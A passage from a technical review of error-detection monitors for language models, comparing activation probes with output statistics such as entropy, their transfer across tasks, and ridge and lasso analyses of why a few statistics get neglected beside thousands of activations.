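The weights a monitor learns for activations often fail on a new task, because the direction in activation space that separates right from wrong answers changes with the task. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks (2025)* found that most pairs of probes trained on different tasks had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and that probes transferred only between tasks whose directions were aligned. Suppose the activations are equally noisy in every direction, and the best direction on the new task gives an AUROC of Φ(z). A probe at an angle θ to that direction then has an AUROC of Φ(z cos θ). If the best direction gives an AUROC of 0.80, a probe with a cosine of 0.5 gets 0.66, and one with a cosine of 0.1 gets 0.53.

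Output statistics such as entropy relate to error in a predictable direction, since a model that spreads its probability widely is usually more likely to be wrong. If that also holds on a new task, the statistics remain useful as the activations become less predictive, and giving the statistics too little weight hurts the monitor's performance more. We can estimate this effect with the invented monitor from the previous section, whose activations fall from an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.55 on a new task while its output statistics stay at 0.70.

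| Output statistics' share of the influence | AUROC on training task | AUROC on new task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9% (neglect) | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 38% (best for the training task) | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 81% (best for the new task) | 0.76 | 0.71 |

A monitor that neglects the output statistics scores 0.03 lower on the training task and 0.08 lower on the new one than a monitor that makes the best use of its training data. A designer who tests only on the training task would see the smaller loss and might well ignore it.

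Real probes show a similar reversal. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) compares probes trained on ten datasets with scores computed from the model's output logits. The probes did much better on data like their training data. With Mistral 7B Instruct, a probe at the answer's own tokens had an AUROC of 0.92 on a set of maths questions, while the best logit score had 0.71. On other datasets, the probes rarely beat the logit score, even though the paper counted an AUROC below 0.5 as if the probe's verdicts had been reversed, which could only raise the probes' scores. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

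Srey and colleagues found that a probe on Qwen3 8B's last-token hidden states had an AUROC of 0.79 on new datasets of the same kind and 0.60 on other kinds of task. A probe on three numbers (entropy and two measures of how much the hidden states vary between layers) had an AUROC of 0.76 on the new datasets and 0.75 on the other kinds of task.

But their results also show that an output statistic can fail to transfer. A probe trained on entropy alone had an average AUROC of 0.42 when tested on a different kind of task, which is below the 0.5 expected from guessing and means it often ranked answers in the wrong order. Entropy did better without a trained probe. On long factual texts, treating higher entropy as a sign of error gave an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.58 for a hidden-state probe trained on short benchmark questions. With Gemma 3 12B the gap was much smaller, 0.61 to 0.59.

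*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness (2026)* found the same thing for a related signal, the entropy of the model's attention. A probe trained on these entropies did no better than their plain average outside its training domain. The advantage of such signals under distribution shift therefore seems to come largely from knowing their direction in advance, and a forest that learns everything from one dataset doesn't use that knowledge.

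The argument also weakens when the training data are varied. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis (2026)* found that probes trained on all domains together in Llama 3.3 70B performed well on every domain, so directions that work across tasks do exist. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs (2024)* reports that, on unseen kinds of task, probes trained on many datasets were about five points more accurate than the better of two baselines, one of which was based on output probability. In Ha and Vo's experiment, adding a second training dataset was not enough to reduce the benefit of the output statistics, which raised AUROC by an average of 0.031 with one dataset and 0.034 with two.

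### What happens as the activations multiply

Ha and Vo predicted that the output statistics would help most beside 300 activations, less beside 4,096 and least beside 20,480. The predicted order held for accuracy in 24 of 36 comparisons. It held in three of nine for Llama 2 on multiple choice, and in seven of nine for each of the other three combinations of model and format. Three sizes can be ordered in six ways, so chance would produce the predicted order in about six of the 36 comparisons. The comparisons share datasets and monitors and aren't independent, but 24 is still far more than six.

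This is the paper's best evidence of underuse. The monitor with 20,480 activations has every feature that the monitor with 300 has, so it could make the same predictions by ignoring the rest. If it does worse on a new task, it is performing worse than its inputs allow. The extra activations don't seem to lower accuracy by themselves. On RACE → MMLU with Llama 2 and no output statistics, accuracy was 61.1% with 300 activations and 61.0% with either 4,096 or 20,480. If that pattern is typical, the extra activations lower accuracy because the monitor uses them in place of the output statistics.

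Size may not be the whole explanation, because the 300 activations in the smallest set were also the ones most correlated with the labels. A monitor with 300 activations picked at random would have separated the effect of size from the effect of choosing the most correlated activations.

The SHAP values show how far the statistics' influence fell. Ha and Vo computed them on test questions from the dataset the monitor was trained on. The table gives the sum of the four or five statistics' mean absolute SHAP values and the statistics' ranks among all features.

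| Monitor | With 300 activations | With 4,096 | With 20,480 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, MMLU | 0.172 (ranks 1–5) | 0.050 (1–5) | 0.011 (1–4, 6) |
| Mistral, SWAG | 0.090 (1, 3, 4, 7, 84) | 0.025 (1, 3, 4, 6, 20) | 0.006 (2, 5, 7, 67, 73) |
| Mistral, Winogrande | 0.082 (1–3, 11) | 0.017 (1–4) | 0.003 (1, 6, 8, 403) |
| Llama 2, Winogrande | 0.038 (1, 2, 7, 44) | 0.008 (1–4) | 0.002 (1, 2, 189, 192) |

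These values are in units of the monitor's score, which runs from 0 to 1. Because signed SHAP values can partly cancel, each sum is an upper limit on how far the group moved the score on average. For Mistral on MMLU, that limit fell by about 94%, from 17 percentage points to about one. The statistics still took five of the top six places because each activation's influence shrank too, so the ranks barely reflect the drop.

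The published tables list only the highest-ranked activations, so the statistics' share of the summed SHAP values in the smallest MMLU monitor could be anywhere from 13% to 89%, depending on how much the 295 unlisted activations contributed.

### Do the failures come from neglect?

Ha and Vo believe that underweighting is the main reason for their mixed results. Their chief example is Llama 2 on SWAG, where no output statistic had the highest SHAP value at any of the three model sizes. They also cite the SWAG and Winogrande monitors in the table above, whose statistics are scattered down the ranking.

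The transfer results don't fit this explanation well. The low ranks come from monitors trained on SWAG, but in four of the five disappointing tests the monitor was trained on MMLU, RACE or both, and SWAG was used only for testing. MMLU and RACE are the datasets where Ha and Vo found the statistics consistently at the top. The comparison of sizes has the same problem. Six of the nine Llama 2 multiple-choice tests broke the predicted order, but only four of the nine used SWAG for training, so at least two of the six must have another cause.

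The statistics also helped monitors with scattered ranks. The AUROC of Mistral's SWAG-trained monitor rose by 0.042 on MMLU and 0.036 on RACE, the two largest gains among Mistral's nine multiple-choice tests. The monitors trained only on Winogrande improved in all four of their tests.

A simpler explanation for Llama 2 is that its option probabilities contain little information about its errors on SWAG. The activations' AUROC there was only 0.53 to 0.55 after transfer, so a useful signal could have helped considerably, yet monitors that had learned to rely on the output statistics got slightly worse. If the statistics are uninformative on SWAG, a monitor trained on SWAG should give them little weight. Ha and Vo raise another possibility among their limitations, which is that the hidden states may already encode similar information on commonsense questions. The statistics would then be redundant,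 and giving them little weight would again be harmless on the training task.

The AUROC of the output statistics alone on SWAG would help decide between these explanations, since a value near 0.5 would suggest that those statistics held little useful information for the monitor to neglect.

### Missing measurements

Ha and Vo don't report results for the output statistics alone on any dataset. Their 32 gains in AUROC show that the joint monitors benefited from the statistics, but a joint monitor can do better than the activations alone and still do worse than the statistics alone. Something close to this happened when Srey and colleagues tested transfer across different kinds of task. A probe on attention weights had an AUROC of 0.53, and adding the average top-choice probability raised it to 0.567, but a probe on that probability alone had 0.571.

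The paper also doesn't report accuracy or AUROC for joint monitors on the datasets they were trained on, although the SHAP values come from those monitors. Readers therefore can't tell whether the forests used the statistics badly even on questions from those datasets or only on the new task.

Ha and Vo also don't state how many random seeds they ran. A random forest depends on random draws, so a second run with the same data would give slightly different results. This matters because many of the multiple-choice changes are only a point or two.

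Ha and Vo also don't say how many features their forest considered at each split in a tree, which could be all of them or a random sample. Liu and colleagues sampled 45. With a sample of that size, at least one of the five output statistics would be available at 55% of splits when there are 300 activations, 5% when there are 4,096 and 1% when there are 20,480. If Ha and Vo kept that setting, much of the fall in SHAP values could come from the sampling, however useful the statistics were. If their forest considered every feature at every split, the statistics were always available and the trees split on activations instead of them.

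## What each group adds to the other in other studies

Several other studies include the test that Ha and Vo left out, of output statistics without activations, usually because the researchers wanted to know what activations add to output statistics. Their results also bear on the opposite question, because

A(a, o) − A(a) = [A(a, o) − A(o)] + [A(o) − A(a)].

The left side is the gain from adding the output statistics to the activations, and the first bracket is the gain from adding the activations to the output statistics. Both gains can be calculated from the AUROC of each group alone and of the two together. If the first bracket is negative, adding the activations lowered the AUROC, which means that the joint monitor's training has gone wrong.

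### Activations added to output statistics

Liu and colleagues, whose monitor Ha and Vo adapted, built versions for different levels of access to the language model. With full access, the monitor uses activations together with entropies and probabilities. With access only to probabilities, it omits the activations, so comparing these two versions shows what activations add. If a company reveals only the model's text, the monitor runs the question and answer through a second, open model and uses that model's activations and entropies. The output statistics then measure how predictable the answer is to a model that didn't write it.

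Liu and colleagues report that activations improved the prediction of answer quality across several tasks, and that the monitors transferred well to new data. They also describe their supervised method as an upper bound on what any unsupervised score, such as plain entropy, can achieve. That holds for the best possible function of the features on data like the training data, but a trained monitor can do worse than that function, as Srey and colleagues' entropy probe did on new kinds of task.

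Liang and colleagues measured how much activations add to output features for three models and three datasets. They first trained a classifier on output features alone, which were strong because they drew on both the token probabilities and 20 sampled answers. They then added hidden-state features and trained the same kind of classifier again.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B Base | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
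| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.884 → 0.908 | 0.893 → 0.897 | 0.894 → 0.899 |
| PopQA | 0.929 → 0.965 | 0.906 → 0.912 | 0.899 → 0.907 |
| MMLU | 0.803 → 0.807 | 0.800 → 0.797 | 0.773 → 0.774 |

AUROC rose in eight of nine cases, but only two of the gains were larger than 0.01, and both came from the same model. In the ninth case, AUROC fell by 0.003, which is too small to count as evidence of bad training. On the open-ended questions, the hidden states helped most with errors that the model made confidently.

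### Six statistics beside 3,584 activations

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) gives the fullest set of numbers. They tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two kinds of cybersecurity question. In the recall task, the model reads about a hacking technique or a software weakness and must give its catalogue identifier. An answer counts as wrong if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist. The other task is multiple choice.

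Besides activations, the monitor uses five blocks of features, only one of which consists of output statistics. That block has 14 features for recall and 6 for multiple choice, including entropies, log-probabilities and agreement between samples. The other four cover the answer chosen, its format, its text and the prompt. A text block can have up to 100,000 word and character features, so the five blocks together are not a small group. Each block has its own logistic regression, as do the activations (3,584 for Qwen), and a second model combines the scores.

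| Model and task | All five blocks | Activations alone | Everything | Gain from activations (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) |

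Activations alone did better on recall than on multiple choice, but they added much less to the other blocks on recall because those blocks were already close to perfect. For Qwen, a classifier given only the identifiers in the answer had an AUROC of 0.983, probably because the model repeatedly invents the same false identifiers and the classifier learns to recognise them. Even a perfect monitor could have raised the AUROC of the five blocks by only 0.011.

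On multiple choice, nearly all of the five blocks' performance came from the block of six statistics. The other four blocks alone gave Qwen an AUROC of 0.568. Adding activations to those four would have raised AUROC by 0.257, but the complete monitor was worse than with the statistics included. A large gain from activations can therefore simply reflect a weak baseline.

Li and colleagues also trained a version of the complete monitor without the statistics block. Comparing the two shows what a handful of statistics adds to activations and text together.

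| Model and task | Without the statistics | With the statistics | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, recall (14 statistics) | 0.9891 | 0.9905 | 0.0014 |
| Llama, recall (14) | 0.9725 | 0.9752 | 0.0027 |
| Qwen, multiple choice (6) | 0.8251 | 0.8487 | 0.0236 |
| Llama, multiple choice (6) | 0.7816 | 0.8061 | 0.0245 |

Adding six numbers to a monitor that already had thousands of activations raised its AUROC by about 0.024. For Qwen, that gain is nearly as large as the gain from adding the activations to everything else. The gains in recall are too small to trust. A numerical fault had affected Qwen's 14 statistics in almost every record. When the researchers rebuilt them, the complete monitor scored 0.9882, slightly below its score without any statistics.

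The multiple-choice gains also need a small correction. Adding the four text and prompt blocks to the activations lowered the monitor's score from 0.8292 to 0.8251 for Qwen and from 0.7916 to 0.7816 for Llama, so some of what the statistics contributed only made up for that loss. The complete monitor scored 0.020 higher than the activations alone for Qwen and 0.015 higher for Llama. A monitor with just the activations and the six statistics would have shown directly what the statistics add to the activations, but Li and colleagues didn't train one.

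For Qwen on multiple choice, the six statistics alone had an AUROC of 0.826, the activations alone had 0.829, and the complete monitor reached 0.849. If the two groups' scores were independent given whether the answer was right, the formula used earlier for the best combination would give 0.91. Most of the gap between 0.849 and 0.91 probably exists because the two groups carry overlapping information, since both come from the same computation. But a better monitor might also have got more from them, and these results aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

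In a further analysis relevant to distribution shift, Li and colleagues divided the identifiers in Qwen's recall task into five blocks and used each block in turn as the test set, which should make memorised identifiers less useful. The AUROC of the five input blocks fell from 0.989 to 0.809. The 14 statistics raised the complete monitor's AUROC from 0.819 to 0.838, a gain of 0.019 compared with 0.001 before, and the rebuilt statistics gave the same result. The labels and activations in this analysis cover only the identifiers in the block under test, so the task isn't quite the same. Still, one would expect this pattern if output statistics matter more when a monitor can't rely on what it learned about particular answers.

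### Features that make a monitor worse

Adding text blocks to the activations lowered AUROC, and so did adding other blocks to the output statistics. For Qwen on multiple choice, the six output statistics scored 0.8256 alone and 0.8198 when combined with the other four blocks. Those four blocks had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.58, so they added mostly noise.

Li and colleagues had anticipated this problem. If the combination of five blocks is worse than one of its own parts, activations get credit for repairing the damage. They therefore ran a non-inferiority check, which tests whether one method is worse than another by more than a set tolerance. For each block k, they computed

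Δ_k = AUROC(all five blocks) − AUROC(block k)

and required the lower confidence bound of every Δ_k to be above −0.02. They had fixed that tolerance before looking at the labels. For Qwen on multiple choice, the difference from the statistics block was −0.006 with a lower bound of −0.011, so the combination passed. Llama's passed more narrowly, with a lower bound of −0.0165.

A result can pass the check despite some loss in performance. About a fifth of the activations' reported gain for Qwen (0.006 of 0.029) only returns the monitor to the level the six statistics had already reached. On recall, the gains from activations are far smaller than the loss the check permits. Li and colleagues therefore added a stricter condition, requiring the lower bound of the gain to exceed 0.02. Of the four main results, only Llama's on multiple choice met it.

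Li and colleagues also required the complete monitor to beat each block on its own, and it did in all four main results. Any loss from combining so many inputs therefore didn't make it worse than the statistics alone.

Their experiments with other classifiers show that a poor fit can look like redundancy. They kept the five output-side scores fixed and changed only the classifier that reads Qwen's activations.

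| Classifier on the activations | Activations alone | With the five blocks | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, ridge penalty | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Logistic regression, lasso penalty | 0.8030 | 0.8445 | 0.0247 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.8085 | 0.8426 | 0.0228 |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.7826 | 0.8242 | 0.0045 |

The interval for the neural network's gain includes zero, so a researcher who had tried nothing else could have concluded that the activations were redundant on multiple choice. The ridge result refutes that conclusion, because it comes from the same activations, questions and output-side scores. The difference of 0.0245 between the two complete monitors is a lower bound on how much the neural-network version lost by using its inputs poorly. Here the neural network underused the larger group, which shows that a group can be underused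 even when it has thousands of features.

The gain from activations also depends on what the output side includes. Llama usually explained its choice, with a median response of 886 characters, while Qwen's median response was a single character. In the main analysis, the text block held only the selected option. When Li and colleagues added the full response, the score for Llama's five blocks rose from 0.7465 to 0.7689, and the gain from activations fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. The complete monitor's score barely changed, at 0.8075. Llama's written explanation therefore contained part of what the activations had seemed to add.

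### Cheap signals that nearly match a probe

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, compared a probe with entropy on a task related to error detection. They wrote physics problems in sets of four that differ only in an irrelevant detail. In one set, the problem is to find the kinetic energy of a moving object, and each version gives a different floor area for the laboratory. The answer stays the same, so a sound solver's confidence should too. They labelled a set as sensitive if the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of at least 1.65 between the first version and any other. The monitor's task is to predict that label, which marks unstable confidence whether or not the answers are wrong.

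The comparison covers 135 sets for Qwen2.5 7B, 70 of them sensitive. The last column shows how many sensitive sets each monitor missed when it raised false alarms on 10% of the stable ones.

| Inputs | AUROC | Brier score | Sensitive sets missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy | 0.727 | 0.214 | 45 of 70 |
| Nine features without activations | 0.705 | 0.229 | 60 of 70 |
| Activations | 0.760 | 0.204 | 50 of 70 |
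| Nine features and activations | 0.772 | 0.224 | 50 of 70 |

The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. The probe's AUROC is 0.033 higher than entropy's, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so the sample is too small to show which method is better. The probe also had an advantage because the researchers picked the best of 28 layers for it.

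The nine-feature model scored 0.022 lower than entropy alone, even though entropy was one of its inputs and it could have matched that score by giving the other eight features no weight. The gap may be chance, but the fitting was clearly unstable. Tuning chose a regularisation setting separately in each of five rounds, and the choices ranged from 0.01 to 100. Seven of the nine features described the problem or the size of its answer, such as the number of words in the prompt. Another was the log-probability of the correct answer, which a monitor in use couldn't compute without knowing that answer. If the gap is real, adding eight features to entropy on a small dataset was enough to lower the score, and none of them were activations.

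Adding activations to the nine features raised AUROC by 0.067, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.137. That gain depends on the baseline, because the joint model beat entropy alone by only 0.045. Adding the nine features to the probe raised AUROC by only 0.012. The joint model also had a worse Brier score than entropy and missed five more sensitive sets. Five sets out of 70 is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a monitor with the best AUROC can do worse than one of its own inputs at the false positive rate where someone would use it.

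Text features that are easy to compute can also perform nearly as well as a probe. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, predicted whether long solutions to hard maths problems would end in a correct answer. They tested Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and their hidden-state probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both. Boosted decision trees had 0.78 and 0.77 using eleven features of the written reasoning, including sentence length and how often the model checked its work or backtracked.

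Adding the probe's score to the eleven text features raised AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, to about 0.81 or 0.82. The text features added at most about 0.01 to the probe's AUROC, so they were nearly redundant with the probe even though they were fairly strong by themselves. The type of classifier mattered almost as much as the choice of inputs, since logistic regression on the same eleven features reached only 0.75 and 0.74.

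How much activations add also depends on the language model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared classifiers that read only the question with probes that read the hidden state before the model began its answer. On a new set of 784 questions, a probe on Qwen3 1.7B predicted correct answers at most three percentage points more accurately than the best question-only classifier. On PopQA and TriviaQA, a probe on Llama 3.2 3B was 21 to 25 points more accurate. The baselines contain no output statistics, so these results can't show that monitors neglect them. But the difference between the results makes it risky to assume that a group of features that is weak for one language model will be weak for another.

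### Output statistics added to hidden states

The designs closest to Ha and Vo's start from hidden states and add a few output statistics. Srey and colleagues found that adding entropy or sequence probability reliably improved hidden-state features, at least on tasks seen in training. This result may not rule out neglect, although it first appears to. They also found that joining the hidden states of all layers did not always help, so adding one or two features of a different kind could help more than adding thousands of activations.

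But the imbalance between the groups was much smaller than in Ha and Vo's monitors. Four of the study's 19 feature types combine different signals, and none of them combines a raw hidden state with an output statistic. One adds sequence probability to a score for how typical the hidden states are of the training data. Another has three numbers, one of which is entropy. A linear probe with so few inputs is unlikely to neglect any of them. The result shows that output statistics contain information that compressed hidden states lack, but not that a probe would learn to use this information if the statistics were combined with 4,096 raw activations.

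The same compressed features held up better on new tasks. Compression may help because it removes activation patterns specific to the training task, and because it leaves fewer features to compete with the output statistics. This comparison can't separate the two effects.

Subhnil and colleagues added output statistics to raw hidden states in an experiment on finding the step at which a solution became unrecoverable. The first version of their networks took only activations as input, 5,120 per step for the smaller model and 8,192 for the larger. The second version also took five numbers from the next-token distribution, including entropy and the probability of the top choice. They trained one kind of network on estimates of how often the model could still reach a correct answer from each step, and another kind only on whether the final answer was right. The scores below are the share of cases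 in which the network chose a step within two steps of the labelled one.

| Network and model | Activations alone | With five statistics | Simple rule based on length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on step estimates, 4B | 0.364 | 0.340 | 0.481 |
| Trained on final answers, 4B | 0.304 | 0.342 | 0.481 |
| Trained on step estimates, 8B | 0.429 | 0.405 | 0.503 |

Scores were lower with the statistics in two rows and higher in the third. Activations outnumbered statistics by over a thousand to one, so these results are consistent with neglect, but they are equally consistent with statistics that contain no information about the failing step. All the networks did worse than a rule that guesses a late step from the length of the solution alone. The researchers also read many of the activations from slightly earlier positions than they had intended. Without a network trained on the five statistics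 alone, we can't tell whether the statistics contained any useful information for the larger networks to neglect.

### Which designs could have detected underuse

Output statistics weren't always the weak group in these studies, although they were usually the small one.

| Study and task | Small group alone | Activations alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen, multiple choice | 0.826 (6 statistics) | 0.829 |
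| Li and colleagues, Qwen, recall | 0.802 (14 statistics) | 0.944 |
| Mishra and colleagues, unstable confidence | 0.727 (entropy) | 0.760 |
| Subhnil and colleagues, final answers | 0.77–0.78 (11 text features) | 0.81 |
| Subhnil and colleagues, failing step | Not tested (5 statistics) | 0.30–0.43 (share located) |

Liu et al., Liang et al., Li et al. and Mishra et al. each compared a monitor that uses both groups with one that leaves out activations. This comparison reveals neglect only when it is severe, and there is mostly no sign of it on data similar to the training data.

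Li and colleagues compared four classifiers on the same inputs, so they could detect a milder shortfall in the use of activations. None of these studies ran an equivalent test for output statistics, such as changing only their scale or penalty. Ha and Vo came closer by varying the number of activations.

The design of Li and colleagues also protects the statistics from the problem that Ha and Vo describe. The six statistics have their own classifier, so they are combined with the activations only after each group has been reduced to a single score. Their gain of 0.024 shows that a few statistics can be useful alongside thousands of activations. To test whether an ordinary joint monitor would achieve the same gain, one would train a single logistic regression on a vector of all 3,584 activations and six statistics, then compare it on the same 1,750 questions with a stacked monitor that uses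 only those two groups.

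## How linear probes and decision forests lose a few numbers among thousands

A single regression on thousands of activations and six statistics could do as well as Li and colleagues' separate scorers, depending on how the fitting method divides weight between the two groups of features. In simple cases, a short calculation shows whether it would.

Medical researchers often combine a few clinical measurements with thousands of gene readings, and they know well that the smaller group can be neglected. Farhadizadeh, Weymann and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and proposed solutions in modeling multimodal medical data*, reviewed 69 studies and listed "imbalance in dimensionality" as one of five recurring challenges. They warned that early fusion may be inadequate when the inputs differ in dimension. But a difference in size doesn't always do harm, and how a small group loses influence depends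 on whether the model is ridge regression, the lasso or a decision forest.

### One perfect statistic beside irrelevant activations

Ridge regression is least-squares regression with a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Suppose a monitor has one output statistic o and d activations a, all with mean zero and variance one. The target y equals o exactly, and the activations are independent random numbers that have nothing to do with it. From n training examples, ridge regression finds the weight b on the statistic and the weights w on the activations that minimise

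Σ_i (y_i − b·o_i − w·a_i)² + λ(b² + |w|²),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Most probes use logistic regression instead, but with balanced labels and a strong penalty the two methods weight the features in nearly the same proportions.

The ideal monitor would ignore the activations and make no errors, but ridge regression does not find it when the number of training examples, n, is much smaller than the number of activations, d. At the minimum of the ridge loss, the weights on the output statistics are b = Σ c_i·o_i and the weights on the activations are w = Σ c_i·a_i, where c_i is the remaining error on example i divided by the ridge penalty λ. With thousands of independent activations, the activation vectors of different examples are almost at right angles, and each has a squared length of about d. The activations therefore contribute about d·c_i to the prediction for example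 i, with little interference from the other examples. Because the activations identify each example, the model can use them to memorise the targets one at a time.

Setting the remaining error equal to λ·c_i gives

o_i − b·o_i − d·c_i = λ·c_i, and so c_i = (1 − b)·o_i / (d + λ).

Putting this into b = Σ c_i·o_i, with Σ o_i² = n, gives

b = n / (n + d + λ).

For a training example, the statistic contributes b·o_i to the prediction and the activations contribute d/n times as much. With n = 500 and d = 4,096, the activations contribute about eight times as much to the fit as the statistic, although they contain no information.

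On a new example, the memorised part becomes noise with variance |w|² = b²·d/n. The correlation between the prediction and the statistic is then

b / √(b² + b²·d/n) = √(n / (n + d)).

The penalty does not affect the correlation, because it shrinks the weight on the statistic and the weights on the activations in the same proportion. With 500 examples and 4,096 activations, b is 0.11 at λ = 0 and the correlation is 0.33. If an answer counts as wrong whenever the statistic is above its average, the statistic alone has an AUROC of 1, while the joint prediction has an AUROC of about 0.65 for normally distributed features.

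These figures assume that different examples are exactly unrelated, which is only roughly true. An exact argument is available at λ = 0, where ridge regression chooses the smallest weights that fit the training data perfectly. These are the true weights projected onto n random directions out of d + 1, so b is n/(d + 1) on average, or 0.12, and the correlation is about 0.35. For any larger penalty, the correlation is between 0.33 and 0.35, so tuning λ can't fix this monitor.

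At λ close to 0, more data raises the correlation to 0.49 with 1,000 examples and 0.70 with 2,000. With 4,097 examples, as many as there are features, only one set of weights fits the data, and it gives the activations zero weight.

Recovery is complete only when the target has no noise. A more realistic statistic has an AUROC of 0.70 by itself, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 with the label when labels are balanced. The table gives the AUROC of a ridge monitor that receives this statistic and 4,096 irrelevant activations. The monitor uses a strong penalty, which suits features like these.

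| Training examples | Statistic alone | Statistic and 4,096 irrelevant activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 5,000 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 50,000 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

This is underuse, and even 50,000 labelled answers don't remove it.

### Irrelevant activations as an extra penalty

In the formula for b, d and λ have the same effect, so adding 4,096 irrelevant activations shrinks the statistic's weight as much as raising λ by 4,096 would. A theorem in *Getting Better from Worse* (2020) makes this connection exact for features with low variance. Adding a large number q of noise features, each with variance λ/q, makes ordinary regression behave like ridge regression with penalty λ.

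Dividing every activation by √d, which is 64 here, puts the monitor in that situation. Each activation now has a variance of 1/4,096, and together they act as a penalty of 1. The statistic's weight becomes 500/501, or 0.998, and the correlation on new data rises above 0.9999. Division helps because the activations of a new example are now too small to disturb the prediction. The larger weight alone wouldn't improve the AUROC, since multiplying a score by a constant doesn't change it.

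The total variance of the irrelevant features therefore matters more than their number. *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition* (2020) reaches the same result for large groups of pure-noise features. If the variance of the noise features is tuned as their number grows, performance converges to that of well-tuned ridge regression on the useful features alone.

With noisy labels, division isn't enough by itself. For the statistic with an AUROC of 0.70 and 500 examples, the joint monitor reaches only 0.64 at λ = 0, because it still uses the activations to memorise the noise in the labels. At λ = 10 it reaches 0.70. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) gives a formula for the best penalty in this kind of problem,

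λ_best = d₀σ² / |β|² − λ_w,

where d₀ is the number of useful features, σ² the variance of the label noise, |β|² the squared length of the true weights and λ_w the penalty that the noise features already supply. For this one statistic, the first term is about 7. The rescaled activations supply 1, which leaves 6 for λ. If the noise features supplied more than 7, the best λ would be negative, which means that the fit would need a correction for too much shrinkage.

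*Regularization Trade-offs with Fake Features* (2022) found in simulations that a large number of irrelevant features can also help by making up for a penalty λ that is set too low. Once λ was large enough, error was lowest with the fewest irrelevant features.

### How real activations depart from the assumptions

Real activations are correlated, so they vary mostly along fewer directions than their number suggests. Suppose the 4,096 activations keep the same total variance but vary along only 50 directions, and the target again equals the statistic. Now 500 examples are enough to distinguish the statistic from the 50 useless directions. But each direction has a variance of about 82, compared with 1 for the statistic, and ridge regression favours features with a large variance because they need only small weights. The result now depends heavily on the penalty, and the correlation on new data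 falls from almost 1 at λ = 100 to about 0.8 at λ = 1,000 and about 0.2 at λ = 10,000. A designer who raises λ to control thousands of activations could therefore lose the statistic.

Real activations are also informative. Liu and colleagues found that some neurons' activations correlate clearly, positively or negatively, with the correctness of answers on TriviaQA. Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B had more of these neurons than Llama 2 7B, and monitors for those two models also performed better. When activations are informative, the weights on them improve predictions, so adding them causes a smaller loss than in the table above, or a gain.

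After the activations are divided by 64, each one needs a weight 64 times as large to keep its effect on the score, and the penalty on that weight is 4,096 times as large. The division helps the probe use a perfect statistic that sits alongside noise, but it may suppress the activations when they are the better group.

The last departure is that activations may carry the same signal as the statistic, which changes what a small weight means.

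### When a tiny weight costs nothing

Suppose m of the activations are exact copies of the output statistic. Ridge regression spreads the weight evenly over these m + 1 identical features, because for a given total weight, the sum of squares is smallest when the weights are equal. *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* states that each of k identical predictors gets 1/k of the weight that one would get alone. Here k is m + 1, so the statistic gets 1/(m + 1) of that weight.

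With n = 500 and λ = 100, a statistic by itself gets a weight of 500/600, or 0.83. If 99 activations are copies of it, its weight falls to 0.01. The hundred weights add up to 0.998, so the monitor's prediction is slightly closer to the target than before. A researcher who looked only at the weights would conclude that the statistic had lost 99% of its influence, although the monitor had lost no accuracy.

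Ranking the two situations by weight alone can even put them in the wrong order. The perfect statistic had a weight of 0.11 among irrelevant activations, where the AUROC fell to 0.65, but a weight of only 0.01 among 99 copies of itself, where the AUROC stayed at 1.

The statistic keeps 1% of the weight whether there are 500 training answers or 500,000, because identical features stay identical however many examples are added.

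This arrangement is harmless only while the activations remain copies of the statistic. If the 99 activations become independent noise with the same variance on a new task, while the statistic still equals the target, the prediction's correlation with the target drops to 1/√100, or 0.1, and the AUROC drops to about 0.55. Ridge regression could not detect this risk from the training data, because nothing there distinguished the statistic from its copies.

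### How the lasso chooses

The lasso penalises the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares, and sets many weights to exactly zero. *Statistical strategies for constructing health risk models with multiple pollutants* describes an efficient way to compute the weights. The algorithm starts with no features and adds the one most correlated with what the current model leaves unexplained. More features enter as the penalty falls.

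The lasso solves the problem that ridge regression cannot. A statistic that equals the target has a correlation of 1 with it, so the lasso selects that statistic first, which leaves no variation in the target for the activations to explain.

The lasso is more likely to drop a weak statistic than a strong one. With thousands of irrelevant neurons, some will correlate with the labels by chance, and the lasso can't distinguish a chance correlation from a real one of the same size. The table gives the typical size of the strongest chance correlation and the AUROC a statistic would need by itself to match it.

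| Training examples | Strongest chance correlation among 4,096 neurons | AUROC needed to match it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 50,000 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

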